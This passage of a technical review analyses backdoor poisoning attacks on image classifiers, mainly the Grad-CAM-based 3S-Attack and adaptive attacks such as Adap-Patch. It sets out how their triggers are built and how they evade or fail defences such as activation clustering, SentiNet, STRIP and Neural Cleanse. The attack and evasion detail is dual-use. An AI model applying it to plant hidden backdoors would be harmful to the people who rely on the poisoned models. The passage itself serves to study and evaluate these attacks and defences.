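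Poisoned and clean images remain somewhat separated in the model's features. Qi and colleagues trained a support vector machine, which finds the best straight boundary between two groups, on images marked as poisoned or clean. It still found a difference, though a much smaller one than for older attacks. The attacks became considerably easier to detect with 1,000 payload samples. Payload samples also have wrong labels.

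A defender can also search for the backdoor without looking for clusters. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only the model and a small set of clean images. For each class, the method calculates the smallest shift in the features that would move all the clean images into that class. An unusually small shift suggests a backdoor, because training on triggered images tends to move the target class's boundary closer to the clean images. The method then fine-tunes the model to resist this shift. Mixing the poisoned training images with clean ones does not by itself defeat this test.

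### Quiet features and failed backdoors

Tajalli and colleagues measured the adaptive attacks at two poisoning rates. These are their CIFAR-10 results on ResNet-18:

| Attack | Poisoned | ASR | Silhouette | CDBI | DSWD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5% | 100% | 0.507 | 0.574 | 2.01 |
| BadNets | 0.3% | 100% | 0.355 | 0.627 | 2.54 |
| Adap-Patch | 5% | 30.1% | 0.254 | 1.29 | 0.765 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.3% | 92.2% | 0.050 | 3.42 | 1.91 |
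| Adap-Blend | 5% | 53.9% | 0.231 | 1.66 | 1.15 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.3% | 87.9% | 0.149 | 5.19 | 2.10 |
| Narcissus | 0.3% | 98.9% | −0.007 | 5.92 | 1.90 |

At 5% poisoning, Adap-Patch has half the silhouette score of BadNets, but it fails on 70% of triggered images. This doesn't count as successful stealth, because a trigger that has little effect on the network barely changes an image's features and so leaves little to detect.

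The 0.3% run is much better evidence, because the attack works and the silhouette score is 0.050. Tajalli and colleagues repeated it with other random seeds and target classes. Over 15 runs, the score ranged from 0.02 to 0.20 and ASR never fell below 71.5%. The lowest score in 28 runs of four other attacks was 0.37. The comparison is somewhat unfair because those runs used 5% poisoning, but even at 0.3% the original BadNets run scored 0.355.

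More poisoning does not usually make a backdoor less effective. When it does so for Adap-Patch, a possible reason is that it also adds more correctly labelled images that contain the trigger, which teach the network to ignore it. The opposite happened on CIFAR-100, where Adap-Patch's attack success rate rose from 3.0% at 0.3% poisoning to 66.7% at 5%.

DSWD gives the opposite result, with Adap-Patch leaving a much larger footprint at 0.3% than at 5%, and almost level with BadNets at 5%. Tajalli and colleagues calculate the silhouette score from poisoned training images, where the trigger is faint, but DSWD from test images, where it is at full strength. Adap-Patch seems to hide its training images well, but this does not show that its test images are hidden.

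DSWD also depends heavily on whether the attack works. On CIFAR-10, every attack with an ASR above 80% had a DSWD of at least 1.62. When BppAttack failed on Imagenette, with an ASR of 1.0%, its DSWD was 0.040. This near-zero value suggests that DSWD compares triggered images with clean images of all classes, a comparison in which any successful attack must produce some distance. If it used only clean images of the target class, a failed attack would have a large DSWD, because its images would still be in their original classes.

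The silhouette score is less predictable for failed attacks. In the same BppAttack run, it was 0.227. A network can memorise the wrong labels of particular training images without learning a trigger that works on new images, and those training images can still form a separate group.

At 0.3% poisoning, Narcissus has a lower silhouette score than Adap-Patch and a higher attack success rate (ASR). Narcissus is a clean-label attack, so its poisoned training images unsurprisingly lie among the clean ones. The silhouette score does not cover test time, when the attacker puts the trigger on images of other classes.

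### The effect of the two-dimensional embedding

Tajalli and colleagues reduce the 512 features to two dimensions with t-SNE before calculating the silhouette score and CDBI. Both scores are calculated entirely from distances, which t-SNE doesn't preserve. t-SNE is a method for drawing maps of complex data that tries to keep close neighbours together, and each run can produce a different map.

To see how much this matters, they recalculated CDBI for 54 backdoored models using the original features, two simpler reductions and 15 t-SNE maps. Different random seeds hardly changed the ranking of the attacks, with average rank correlations of at least 0.93 (1 means the same order), though the CDBI values varied by 12–14%. The t-SNE rankings agreed only moderately with those from the original features, with correlations of 0.52 on CIFAR-10, 0.53 on CIFAR-100 and 0.84 on Imagenette.

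They did not repeat this test for the silhouette score, but the score uses the same maps and probably has a similar problem. The map alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 0.507 and 0.050, especially since Qi and colleagues found a similar gap with a different network (0.474 for BadNets and 0.086 for Adap-Patch). Smaller gaps, such as the one between WaNet and Blend, could change with the choice of representation.

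How well a trigger is hidden in the model's features also depends on the victim's choice of network. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the BadNets patch had an ASR of 100% on three networks. Its silhouette score was 0.507 on ResNet-18 and 0.515 on VGG16, another convolutional network, but 0.263 on ViT-Small, a transformer. An attacker who supplies only data therefore cannot know in advance how well a trigger will be hidden.

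## The 3S-Attack: a trigger taken from class features with Grad-CAM

An attacker who can only supply data does not know which features the victim's network will learn. Yin and colleagues assume that networks trained on similar data will rely on similar parts of a picture. Their attacker therefore trains a separate network, finds which parts of a target-class picture it relies on, and builds the trigger from those parts. They published the method in July 2025 as the 3S-Attack, named for spatial (pixel), spectral (frequency) and semantic (feature) space, and present it as the first backdoor hidden in all three.

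### How Grad-CAM finds the important regions

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a way to show which regions of a picture led a network to its answer. It uses feature maps from the network's last convolutional layer, where features are fairly abstract but still have a position. Each map is a coarse grid showing how strongly one learned feature, such as a beak-like shape, appears at each place.

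Let $y^c$ be the network's score for class $c$ and $A^k$ the $k$-th feature map, with $Z$ grid positions. Grad-CAM first gives each map a weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The gradient inside the sum is the rate at which the class score rises when the activation at position $(i,j)$ rises. Averaging over the grid gives one number for the whole map. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

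$$L^c = \max\left(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Suppose a network has two feature maps on a 2×2 grid. The first responds to feathers and has a weight of 0.5 for "bird". Its values are 4 and 0 in the top row and 2 and 0 in the bottom row. The second responds to asphalt and has a weight of −0.2. Its values are 5 in both right-hand cells and 0 elsewhere. The weighted sum is 2 and −1 in the top row and 1 and −1 in the bottom row. Grad-CAM sets the negative values to zero, so only the left side is highlighted. Selvaraju and colleagues drop these values because they probably belong to other classes, and found that keeping them made the maps worse at locating objects.

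The heatmap has the same coarse grid as the feature maps, and software enlarges it to fit the picture. The grid was 14×14 for two of the networks in the original work, but it is much coarser for small pictures. For a 32×32 image, a standard VGG-11, one of the networks in Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, has a last-layer grid of 2×2. Enlarging it produces smooth shading across the picture that doesn't trace the outline of an object such as a bird. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that heatmaps from these layers distinguish classes less well.

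Even on large photographs, the region that Grad-CAM highlights is only a rough guide to where the object is. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest highlighted area in ImageNet pictures. With the VGG-16 network, the label was wrong for 30.4% of pictures, and either the label or the box was wrong for 56.5%. The box was therefore wrong for more than a third of the pictures that the network labelled correctly.

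### From a class picture to a poisoned picture

The 3S-Attack has six steps:

1. The attacker trains a stand-in classifier on clean data. It needs only acceptable accuracy.
2. The attacker picks one or more pictures from the target class and uses Grad-CAM to make a heatmap of the regions that the stand-in relied on.
3. A program multiplies each picture by its heatmap, which darkens the regions that the stand-in ignored.
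4. The program applies the DCT to the original and to the darkened copy. The coefficients that barely differ between them become the trigger, with the values they had in the original.
5. In each picture that the attacker wants to poison, the program moves the same coefficients part of the way towards the trigger's values, and then reverses the DCT.
6. If a pixel has changed by more than a fixed limit, the program reduces the change to that limit. It also clips values outside the valid range.

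The attack uses Grad-CAM to hide the trigger in feature space. If the trigger consists of features that networks already use for the target class, poisoned pictures should activate much the same neurons as clean ones. To hide the trigger in frequency space, the attack changes few coefficients, typically 1–5% of them. Yin and colleagues added the pixel limit to hide it in pixel space, because changing the DCT alone left visible artefacts in early experiments.

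No step hides the wrong label, because this is a dirty-label attack.

Hiding in feature space depends on a network's activations, which the stand-in may not predict. Yin and colleagues' argument for the stand-in concerns which parts of an image networks rely on. Two networks may both rely on a bird's head but represent it with quite different features, and Grad-CAM's heatmap doesn't show which features were active because it adds all the feature maps together. The stand-in also needs training data. In the published pseudocode, Algorithm 1, the attacker trains it on the same dataset they then poison, which suits a data supplier better than a stranger who posts a few pictures online.

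### Selection and interpolation on four pixels

A single row of four pixels is enough to follow the calculation. Suppose the target-class picture is the row (100, 140, 60, 20) and the heatmap is (1, 1, 0.5, 0). Multiplying them gives the darkened row (100, 140, 30, 0). The orthonormal DCT of each row has four coefficients:

| Coefficient | Original | Darkened | Difference | Smaller as share of larger |
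|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 135 | 25 | 84% |
| 1 | 73.9 | 95.1 | 21.2 | 78% |
| 2 | −40 | −35 | 5 | 88% |
| 3 | −30.6 | −44.8 | 14.2 | 68% |

Algorithm 1 selects coefficients whose difference is below a threshold. With a threshold of 10, the trigger is coefficient 2 with the value −40.

Yin and colleagues describe the rule differently in their list of parameters, where a coefficient qualifies if its "numerical similarity percentage" is above a threshold. If that percentage is the one in the last column, a threshold of 80% selects coefficient 0 as well as coefficient 2. Raising the threshold lets in more coefficients if it is a limit on the difference, but fewer if it is a minimum similarity. They report that a higher threshold adds coefficients to the trigger, which fits Algorithm 1.

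That version depends on how the software scales the DCT. The formula in the paper has a factor of 1/4, which JPEG uses for blocks of 8×8 pixels. This factor makes most coefficients four times as large as in an orthonormal DCT on a 32×32 picture, and sixteen times as large on a 128×128 one. If the experiments used this formula, the same threshold would be much stricter on larger pictures.

In a row from another class, (90, 70, 60, 60), coefficient 2 equals 10. Moving it 20% of the way to −40 gives 0, a change of −10. The cosine pattern for this coefficient is (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5), so the pixels change by (−5, 5, 5, −5) and the poisoned row is (85, 75, 65, 55). The last pixel changes as much as the others, even though the heatmap gave the last pixel of the target-class row no weight.

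### Two versions of the ratio

Yin and colleagues call the 20% in this example the "poison distance ratio" and define it as how far a coefficient moves towards the trigger. If $F_x$ is the coefficient in the clean picture, $F_t$ its value in the trigger and $\lambda$ the ratio, the new coefficient should be

$$F' = (1-\lambda)F_x + \lambda F_t$$

In Algorithm 1 the two weights are the other way round:

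$$F' = (1-\lambda)F_t + \lambda F_x$$

At a ratio of 0.2, the second formula turns 10 into −30 and changes each pixel by 20 levels, four times as much as the first. At a ratio of 1, the first formula copies the trigger's value, while the second leaves the picture unchanged.

They probably used the first formula, because they report that ASR generally rises with the ratio, and under the second formula a higher ratio would weaken the trigger. Similar attacks also apply the ratio to the trigger, including *FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021), which mixes Fourier amplitudes, and *FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026), a backdoor for models that describe pictures in words. Because of the mismatch, a published ratio of 0.2 could mean either a weak trigger or a strong one, but this doesn't undermine the idea of the attack.

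### What is left of the class features

Despite the name "semantic", the 3S-Attack is unlikely to carry anything recognisable from the target class into other pictures, because it uses the DCT. If Grad-CAM marks a beak in the top left corner, the attack does not put a beak there in the poisoned picture. Each DCT coefficient is the weight of a wave that covers the whole picture, so changing one alters pixels everywhere. Wang, Yao and colleagues showed this for FTrojan by magnifying the trigger's pixel values, which revealed a pattern scattered across the image.

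What it does insert can be written down exactly. Let $P$ be a filter that keeps only the selected coefficients, $t$ the target-class picture and $x$ the clean one. Because the DCT is linear, the picture before the pixel limit is

$$x' = x + \lambda\,(Pt - Px)$$

The attack adds the same faint pattern, $\lambda Pt$, to every poisoned picture and weakens the picture's own content at the pattern's frequencies. Chen, Liu and colleagues used the same formula to blend faint glasses into faces, but here it is applied to only a few frequencies. Because the pattern uses only 1–5% of the coefficients, it is unlikely to look like an object.

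The pattern does come from a picture of the target class, and Grad-CAM has some influence on which waves it contains. If $S$ is the heatmap and $D$ the DCT, the difference that decides whether a coefficient qualifies is

$$D(t) - D(S\odot t) = D\big((1-S)\odot t\big)$$

The right-hand side is the DCT of what the darkening removed, so a coefficient qualifies if the removed part contributes almost nothing to it. Suppose the target picture shows a bird against a clear sky and the heatmap covers the bird evenly. The sky has almost no fine detail, so most of the fine waves come from the bird and their coefficients qualify. In this case the selected coefficients describe the bird's texture, but not its position or shape.

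A coefficient can also qualify because it is close to zero in both versions, as many of a photograph's high-frequency coefficients are. In an extreme case, the heatmap is 0.5 everywhere, so it contains no information about the bird and darkening halves every coefficient. The rule in Algorithm 1 would still select the smallest coefficients in the picture as a trigger. A similarity rule would avoid this because every coefficient would be 50% similar, so either all of them would qualify or none would.

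The published image quality suggests that the trigger does not consist only of such tiny coefficients. On CIFAR-10, the typical pixel change is about 4 levels. If that change is concentrated in 1–5% of the coefficients, each one moves by roughly 20 to 40 on the orthonormal scale. That is larger than most high-frequency coefficients in a photograph, so some of the selected waves must be broader and stronger.

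None of this establishes that class features make the attack work. Other dirty-label attacks succeed with triggers unrelated to the target class, such as FTrojan's two fixed frequencies. Yin and colleagues did not compare their trigger with one made from the same number of randomly chosen coefficients, a test that would show whether Grad-CAM contributes anything. Nor did they report whether the trigger makes a clean network more likely to predict the target class, as it should if it carries that class's features. They concede that the attack is not fully hidden in feature space.

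### Attack success and image quality

Yin and colleagues compared the 3S-Attack with ISSBA, WaNet, BppAttack and FIBA on five datasets. Animal-10 has photographs of ten kinds of animal at 128×128 pixels. "Best other" is the highest score among the other attacks on each measure, so it may come from a different attack in each column.

| Dataset | ASR | Best other | PSNR | Best other | SSIM | Best other |
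|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.47% | 99.10% | 46.01 dB | 39.22 dB | 0.943 | 0.892 |
| GTSRB | 94.12% | 98.31% | 32.78 dB | 31.22 dB | 0.979 | 0.943 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.29% | 93.36% | 35.65 dB | 29.95 dB | 0.969 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100 | 92.38% | 93.06% | 31.68 dB | 30.69 dB | 0.946 | 0.927 |
| Animal-10 | 97.42% | 99.87% | 30.83 dB | 29.59 dB | 0.962 | 0.966 |

The attack works on all five datasets, although on each one another attack has a higher ASR. The 3S-Attack has the highest PSNR on every dataset, but its lead over WaNet is less than 2 dB on GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Animal-10. On Animal-10, where the typical pixel change is about 7 levels, BppAttack has a slightly higher SSIM.

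On CIFAR-10, the 3S-Attack loses its lead when it is compared with the scores that Tajalli and colleagues measured for the other attacks. BppAttack then has a higher PSNR, and WaNet has a higher SSIM.

FIBA may have been at a disadvantage too. Yin and colleagues measured a PSNR of 15.50 dB and an ASR of 65.85% for it on CIFAR-10. They describe FIBA as replacing the low frequencies of one picture with those of another. The original attack mixes in only 15–20% of the trigger picture's amplitude, and Feng, Ma and colleagues measured an ASR of 99.53% with it on photographs of skin lesions. The change to the pixels is proportional to the share mixed in, so mixing in 15% instead of replacing everything would raise PSNR by about 16.5 dB, to roughly 32 dB. If Yin and colleagues did use full replacement, their results are weak evidence of how FIBA performs as published.

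The comparison leaves out benign accuracy. This matters for a trigger built from the target class, because clean pictures of other classes might contain some of the same waves by chance.

### How the pixel limit can undo the trigger

Yin and colleagues found that ASR generally rises when the attacker poisons more pictures, selects more coefficients, moves them further or allows larger pixel changes. But on CIFAR-10, selecting very many coefficients lowered ASR. According to them, the selected waves then add up to pixel changes above the limit, and cutting these back undoes part of the change in frequency space.

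The four-pixel row shows how this can happen. Suppose the trigger requires a change of 20 in coefficient 1 and −40 in coefficient 2. The pixels would have to change by about (−6.9, 25.4, 14.6, −33.1). With a limit of 10 levels, the actual change is (−6.9, 10, 10, −10), and the DCT of that change is quite different from the intended one:

| Coefficient | Intended change | Change after the limit |
|---|---|---|
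| 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 2 | −40 | −18.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 |

The limit removes nine tenths of the change in coefficient 1 and about half of the change in coefficient 2. Because it applies to each pixel separately, it weakens some waves more than others, and how much of each wave remains depends on the other waves in the same picture. Two poisoned pictures can therefore contain different versions of the trigger, which makes the trigger harder for a network to learn.

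The limit also changes coefficients 0 and 3, which were not part of the trigger. In a full image, it can spread small changes over many frequencies that the attacker did not mean to change. It may therefore make the trigger less visible in pixel space while leaving more traces in frequency space.

Yin and colleagues call the limit on pixel changes a safeguard that has no effect in most cases. But they also report that raising it generally increases ASR, which could not happen if the changes were already below it. Both statements can be true if their usual limit was loose and they also tested stricter ones.

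## Does a natural heatmap show that a trigger is hidden?

Yin and colleagues use Grad-CAM first to build the 3S-Attack's trigger and then to argue that the trigger is hard to detect. When they put a BadNets patch on road signs and animal photographs, the heatmap highlighted the patch. With the 3S trigger, it highlighted the sign or the animal, much as it does in clean pictures. But a heatmap can look natural for reasons unrelated to how well a trigger is hidden among the network's features.

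### Defences that follow the heatmap

A patch that changes the label by itself must cause a strong response at its position, so Grad-CAM tends to highlight it. Two well-known defences rely on the assumption, as *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes it, that a backdoored model always "focuses" on the trigger.

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, cut out the highlighted region and test it on other pictures. Their program works in three steps:

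1. It computes the heatmap for the predicted label and keeps every point with at least 15% of the maximum intensity.
2. This region may include part of the real object. The program therefore finds two other labels that the network gives to parts of the picture, and subtracts the regions highlighted for those.
3. It pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean pictures and counts how many of them now get the suspect picture's label.

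A large piece of any picture, pasted onto another, can change the label just by covering the object underneath. The program therefore repeats the third step with random noise replacing the region's contents, and records the network's average confidence. A small trigger changes many labels, but noise in the same place leaves the network confident. SentiNet flags pictures whose two scores are outliers relative to those of clean pictures. Yin and colleagues describe SentiNet as covering the region to see whether the prediction changes, but they omit the transfer to other pictures.

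On a face-recognition network with a square trigger, SentiNet caught 365 of 368 successful attacks and flagged one of 400 clean pictures. It did less well on stop signs with a yellow flower, a trigger from the BadNets work, catching 114 of 134 and flagging 19 of 145 clean signs. Chou and colleagues attribute this to that network's coarser heatmap, a 12×12 grid.

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) repairs the picture instead of rejecting it. It replaces the highlighted region with a grey box, fills the box using a generative network trained to restore missing parts of pictures, and classifies the result. On CIFAR-10, the repair reduced the ASR of an 8×8 flower trigger from 100% to 0.25%. The network labelled 90.1% of the repaired pictures correctly, about the same as a clean network on clean pictures. Pictures with large triggers are harder to repair. When the trigger covered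 a quarter of a road-sign picture, ASR after the repair was still only 1.93%, but accuracy fell to 80.6%.

SentiNet and Februus are both meant for triggers in one or a few places. Chou and colleagues say that triggers without a single location may be a challenge for SentiNet, and Doan and colleagues exclude noise-like triggers from Februus's threat model. Yin and colleagues conclude from their heatmaps that the 3S-Attack bypasses defences derived from Grad-CAM, though they do not report testing it against SentiNet or Februus. Their conclusion is probably right, but any trigger spread over the whole picture might have the same advantage.

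Some local triggers also escape detection by heatmap, so a natural heatmap doesn't rule out even a patch. Doan and colleagues tried training a network with a penalty on the heatmaps of triggered pictures, and found that a strong penalty lowered both accuracy and ASR. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports a more successful attack, in which the heatmap stays on a dog's head while a trigger elsewhere changes the label. In *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023), SentiNet was ineffective against optimised triggers because Grad-CAM could not locate them accurately.

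### From similar regions to hidden features

Yin and colleagues do not set out their reasoning in numbered steps, but it amounts to this:

1. Networks trained on similar data rely on similar regions of a picture.
2. A trigger made from the target class's features therefore activates the features that clean pictures activate.
3. Heatmaps of triggered pictures therefore look natural.
4. The trigger is therefore hidden in feature space.

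The claim about similar regions is plausible for clean pictures, but Yin and colleagues don't measure it, for example by computing the overlap between heatmaps from separately trained networks. On small pictures, even a high overlap would mean little, since a grid of 2×2 cells leaves few ways for heatmaps to differ. The larger problem is that the victim learns from triggered pictures with false labels and the stand-in doesn't. The stand-in's heatmaps therefore show which regions matter in clean pictures, but not which features the victim will learn to use for triggered ones.

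Even a trigger that carried the target class's features would leave the rest of the picture in place. Suppose a network has one feature for horses and one for dogs, and clean pictures of horses score 10 on the horse feature and 0 on the dog feature. An attacker adds a perfect "horse" trigger to a picture of a dog, which then scores 10 for horse and 8 for dog. The network classifies the picture as a horse because the horse score is higher, but an analyst who plots both features can separate the triggered dogs from the real horses. To prevent this separation, the attacker would also have to suppress the dog feature while keeping the dog recognisable to people.

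The poisoned data doesn't push the network to use the horse features either. In the 3S-Attack, every triggered training picture carries the target label, so the network can learn the faint pattern as a shortcut and ignore everything else. Qi and colleagues included correctly labelled triggered pictures to discourage such a shortcut, but the 3S-Attack has none.

Yin and colleagues also describe their attack as the first to hide in feature space using only poisoned data. But Qi and colleagues had presented two data-only attacks with the same aim in 2022, and both largely evaded the three feature-based defences described earlier.

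### Natural heatmaps without class features

The only direct evidence that triggered pictures produce natural-looking Grad-CAM heatmaps is the set of examples Yin and colleagues show from two datasets. They give no score for how similar the heatmaps are. Even if the examples are typical, something other than class features could make the heatmaps look natural.

A spread-out trigger can disappear from a heatmap because of the way software displays it. Programs often rescale each heatmap so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Take a 2×2 heatmap for one class, and let a trigger add 10 either to every cell or only to the last:

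| Picture | Values before rescaling | Values after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6, 2, 4, 2 | 1, 0, 0.5, 0 |
| Trigger everywhere | 16, 12, 14, 12 | 1, 0, 0.5, 0 |
| Trigger in the last cell | 6, 2, 4, 12 | 0.4, 0, 0.2, 1 |

The trigger that covers the whole picture adds 40 in total, four times as much as the patch, but doesn't show up on the finished heatmap. Real triggers are never this even, and a network may respond more to one part of a spread-out pattern than to the rest. The heatmap would then show that part.

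WaNet is the clearest real case. Its trigger is a slight warp of the whole picture, with nothing taken from the target class. Nguyen and Tran drew heatmaps for the highest-scoring label, which for warped pictures was the attacker's target, and found that they looked like those of a clean model. Their explanation, which the table also suggests, is that the warp covers the entire image, whereas a patch can be detected because it affects only a small region.

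Whether a heatmap reveals a trigger depends more on the trigger's location than on its faintness. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), which introduced ISSBA, compares that attack's noise with a white square blended into one corner at 10% strength. Grad-CAM found the square but missed the noise, even though the square was much fainter. On ImageNet pictures, the square had a PSNR of 45.8 dB and the noise 27.2 dB, so the noise had an MSE about 70 times as large.

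An attacker who can change every pixel can even choose the heatmap. Chou and colleagues optimised noise over a whole picture until its heatmap was visually identical to that of a picture with a patch. When they confined the noise to a small area, the heatmap stayed near that area. Because a heatmap is fairly hard to manipulate with a patch but easy with a pattern the size of the picture, it is much weaker evidence about whole-picture patterns.

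Ma, Wei and colleagues (2024) give a more extreme example in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*. They change pixel values by at most one level, so that nearly all of them become even numbers after a fixed multiplication and rounding. They also add a path to the network that bypasses all the convolutional layers. If enough of the numbers are even, this path adds a large value to the averaged features just before the final layer. When they added the trigger to the pictures of one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 81% to 73%, about the drop expected if the network misclassified every picture in that class.

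Ma and colleagues found similar heatmaps with and without the trigger, and attribute this to how subtle the trigger is. The design of the network is a better explanation. If $\bar A^k$ is the average of feature map $k$ over $Z$ grid positions, $w_k^c$ its weight in the score for class $c$, and $b(x)$ the value added by the extra path, then, leaving out a constant,

$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c\left(\bar A^k + b(x)\right), \qquad \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

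The backdoor's contribution $b(x)$ does not appear in the gradient or change the feature maps, so Grad-CAM cannot detect it, however large it is. But $b(x)$ shifts all the averaged features at once, and activation clustering examines those features. The heatmap therefore looks natural even though the trigger is obvious in feature space. This example shows that a natural heatmap does not always mean the trigger is hidden. Because the attacker redesigns the network, it does not show how often that inference fails for poisoned data.

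Lilith is weaker evidence than it appears. Feng and colleagues show heatmaps for six triggers and note that the highlighted areas vary instead of concentrating in one place. But they drew the heatmaps with a clean model, which never learned the backdoor, so the heatmaps cannot show where a backdoored model detects the trigger. They also optimise the triggers towards the target class in a stand-in network, so Lilith is not a clear case of a trigger without class features.

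*Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (2024) also presents heatmaps as evidence of "superior stealthiness", reporting that Grad-CAM highlighted the mouth for one trigger and the whole face for another.

### What a heatmap leaves out

Even an accurate heatmap discards most of the information that a feature analysis would use. For a 128×128 image, the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet-18 outputs 512 feature maps on a 4×4 grid, and Grad-CAM reduces these 8,192 numbers to 16, one for each grid cell.

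Suppose two features, A and B, each have a weight of 0.5 for the target class. At one grid position, a clean picture scores 4 on A and 0 on B, while a triggered picture scores 0 on A and 4 on B. Both give a heatmap value of 2, because the heatmap shows where the support for a label comes from but not which features provide it. Clustering the pictures by their scores on A and B would separate them.

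WaNet seems to do something like this. In the benchmark by Tajalli and colleagues, its poisoned training images formed a fairly distinct group, despite the natural heatmaps that Nguyen and Tran had reported. But when Nguyen and Tran used Spectral Signatures to compare 5,000 clean images with 1,172 warped ones, the scores of the two groups overlapped completely. These results could both be right, because Spectral Signatures scores images along a single direction and Nguyen and Tran controlled the training of their network. No one could have predicted either result from the heatmaps.

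### How the 3S-Attack fared against other defences

Yin and colleagues tested five further defences on two datasets:

| Defence | GTSRB (road signs) | Animal-10 |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Fails | Fails |
| Fine-pruning | Fails | Fails |
| Frequency detector | Flags 1.46% of triggered images | Flags 0.98% |
| Neural Cleanse | Detects the backdoor | Misses it (index 1.73, threshold 2) |
| Activation clustering | Detects the backdoor | Detects the backdoor |

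STRIP blends a suspect picture with many clean ones and checks how much the network's answers vary. It measures this by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to class $i$. With ten classes, a network that puts 91% on one class and 1% on each of the others has an entropy of 0.72 bits, while one that spreads its answer evenly has 3.32. A BadNets patch keeps forcing the same label whatever STRIP blends in, so its entropy is suspiciously low. Triggered 3S pictures had about the same entropies as clean ones.

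This shows that the 3S trigger is fragile. Blending two pictures equally halves the trigger's change to every DCT coefficient and adds the second picture's content at the same frequencies. WaNet passes STRIP for a similar reason, since blending breaks the warp. ISSBA also resists STRIP. A trigger that is easy to disrupt can still produce unusual features when intact.

Fine-pruning feeds clean pictures to the network and removes the neurons that respond least, on the theory that some of them serve only the backdoor. It then normally retrains the network briefly. As Yin and colleagues pruned more neurons, benign accuracy fell earlier and faster than ASR, so the defence could not remove the backdoor without a large loss of benign accuracy. They suggest that the trigger shares neurons with ordinary features.

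That is closer to evidence about feature space than the heatmaps are, but it doesn't show that the features look normal. One neuron may respond to fur and another to red borders, and each will be active on some clean pictures. A trigger that activates both together uses no dormant neuron but still produces a combination that no clean picture has. A trigger can also share neurons with clean pictures without using class features. ISSBA kept an ASR above 95% with 20% of neurons pruned, and WaNet's backdoor also survived pruning.

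The frequency detector, trained on generic manipulations of clean images, flagged 1.46% of the triggered GTSRB images. Yin and colleagues report a "detection rate" of 98.54% for benign images, which presumably means the detector passed them. If so, its false-alarm rate was also 1.46%, and the trigger made no difference to how often it flagged images. The detector may have flagged the same pictures with and without the trigger, which would explain the exact match, but the paper does not comment on it. On Animal-10, the detector flagged 0.98% of triggered images and no clean ones.

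The detector also flagged 6.11% of WaNet images on GTSRB and 4.36% on Animal-10, but at least 98% of images for each of the other four attacks. Gao and colleagues reported a much higher rate for WaNet and a much lower one for FIBA in their DUBA paper, using the same kind of detector. These differences suggest that the result depends heavily on how a team trains the detector and implements the attacks. Yin and colleagues do not report retraining the detector on 3S images. A defender with examples could do so, and the trigger always moves the same coefficients towards the same values.

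### Neural Cleanse and activation clustering

Neural Cleanse needs the trained model and some clean pictures. For each class it searches for the smallest patch or pattern that sends any picture to that class, and measures the pattern's size $s_c$. A backdoor should make the target class unusually easy to reach. The defence expresses this as an anomaly index,

$$I_c = \frac{\left|s_c - \mathrm{median}(s)\right|}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{MAD}}$$

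where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. An unusually small pattern with an index above 2 counts as a backdoor.

On GTSRB the target class's index was well above the threshold, but on Animal-10 it was 1.73, close to the 1.65 that a clean class reached. Yin and colleagues say the reasons are hard to pinpoint, and mention the greater complexity of the animal pictures. Complexity could matter if it makes the pattern sizes of clean classes vary more, because that variation lowers the target class's index. If five classes need patterns of size 12, 45, 50, 55 and 60, the smallest has an index of 5.1. If the sizes are 12, 30, 50, 70 and 90, its index is only 1.3, so a backdoor that is equally easy to activate can go undetected.

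The detection on GTSRB also counts against the claim that the trigger works through existing class features. Nguyen and Tran found that the smallest pattern for "airplane" in a clean network looked like an airplane and was big enough to overwrite the picture. If the 3S-Attack used only features a clean network already has, the smallest pattern for its target class should be of ordinary size. An abnormally small pattern suggests that training created a shortcut. Yin and colleagues similarly propose that the network may learn subtle pixel patterns shared by all the poisoned samples.

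Activation clustering tests the claim about feature space most directly, and it detected the attack on both datasets. The target class consistently had a higher silhouette score than the clean classes. This is a serious failure for the attack because activation clustering is a fairly weak test. It missed the Blend and ISSBA images that SPECTRE found.

Yin and colleagues concede that the attack "does not yet achieve complete semantic stealth". They explain that the attacker cannot control how training organises the victim's network, so some neurons may come to detect the trigger even though its designer meant it to activate ordinary ones. They also distinguish matching heatmaps from matching activations. The abstract and list of contributions still present the attack as hidden in all three spaces.

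The concession does not settle whether Grad-CAM helped partially. The published results do not compare the 3S-Attack's silhouette scores with those of BadNets, so it is unclear whether the poisoned images are even somewhat closer to clean ones than usual.

### A test that would support the claim

Evidence that a trigger is hidden in feature space has to come from the features. *DSBA* (2026), an attack on image encoders trained without labels, reports Grad-CAM heatmaps and a test with Beatrix, which detects anomalies in a network's features. Beatrix detected more than 96.9% of the poisoned samples from an earlier attack, but its accuracy against DSBA was below 50% on two datasets. This result is much better evidence of hiding in feature space than a heatmap, though it shows only that one detector failed.

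A convincing test of the 3S-Attack would train several victim networks on the poisoned data, including some with a different architecture from the stand-in. Researchers would then compare the full feature vectors of triggered pictures with those of clean pictures from the target class. They could run several detectors and, as Qi and colleagues did, train a simple classifier on pictures they know to be triggered or clean. A real defender rarely has those labels, so failure even with them would be strong evidence that the two groups overlap. The test should cover poisoned training images and triggered test images separately. It should also report ASR for each network, because triggered images also have normal features in a network that never learned the backdoor.

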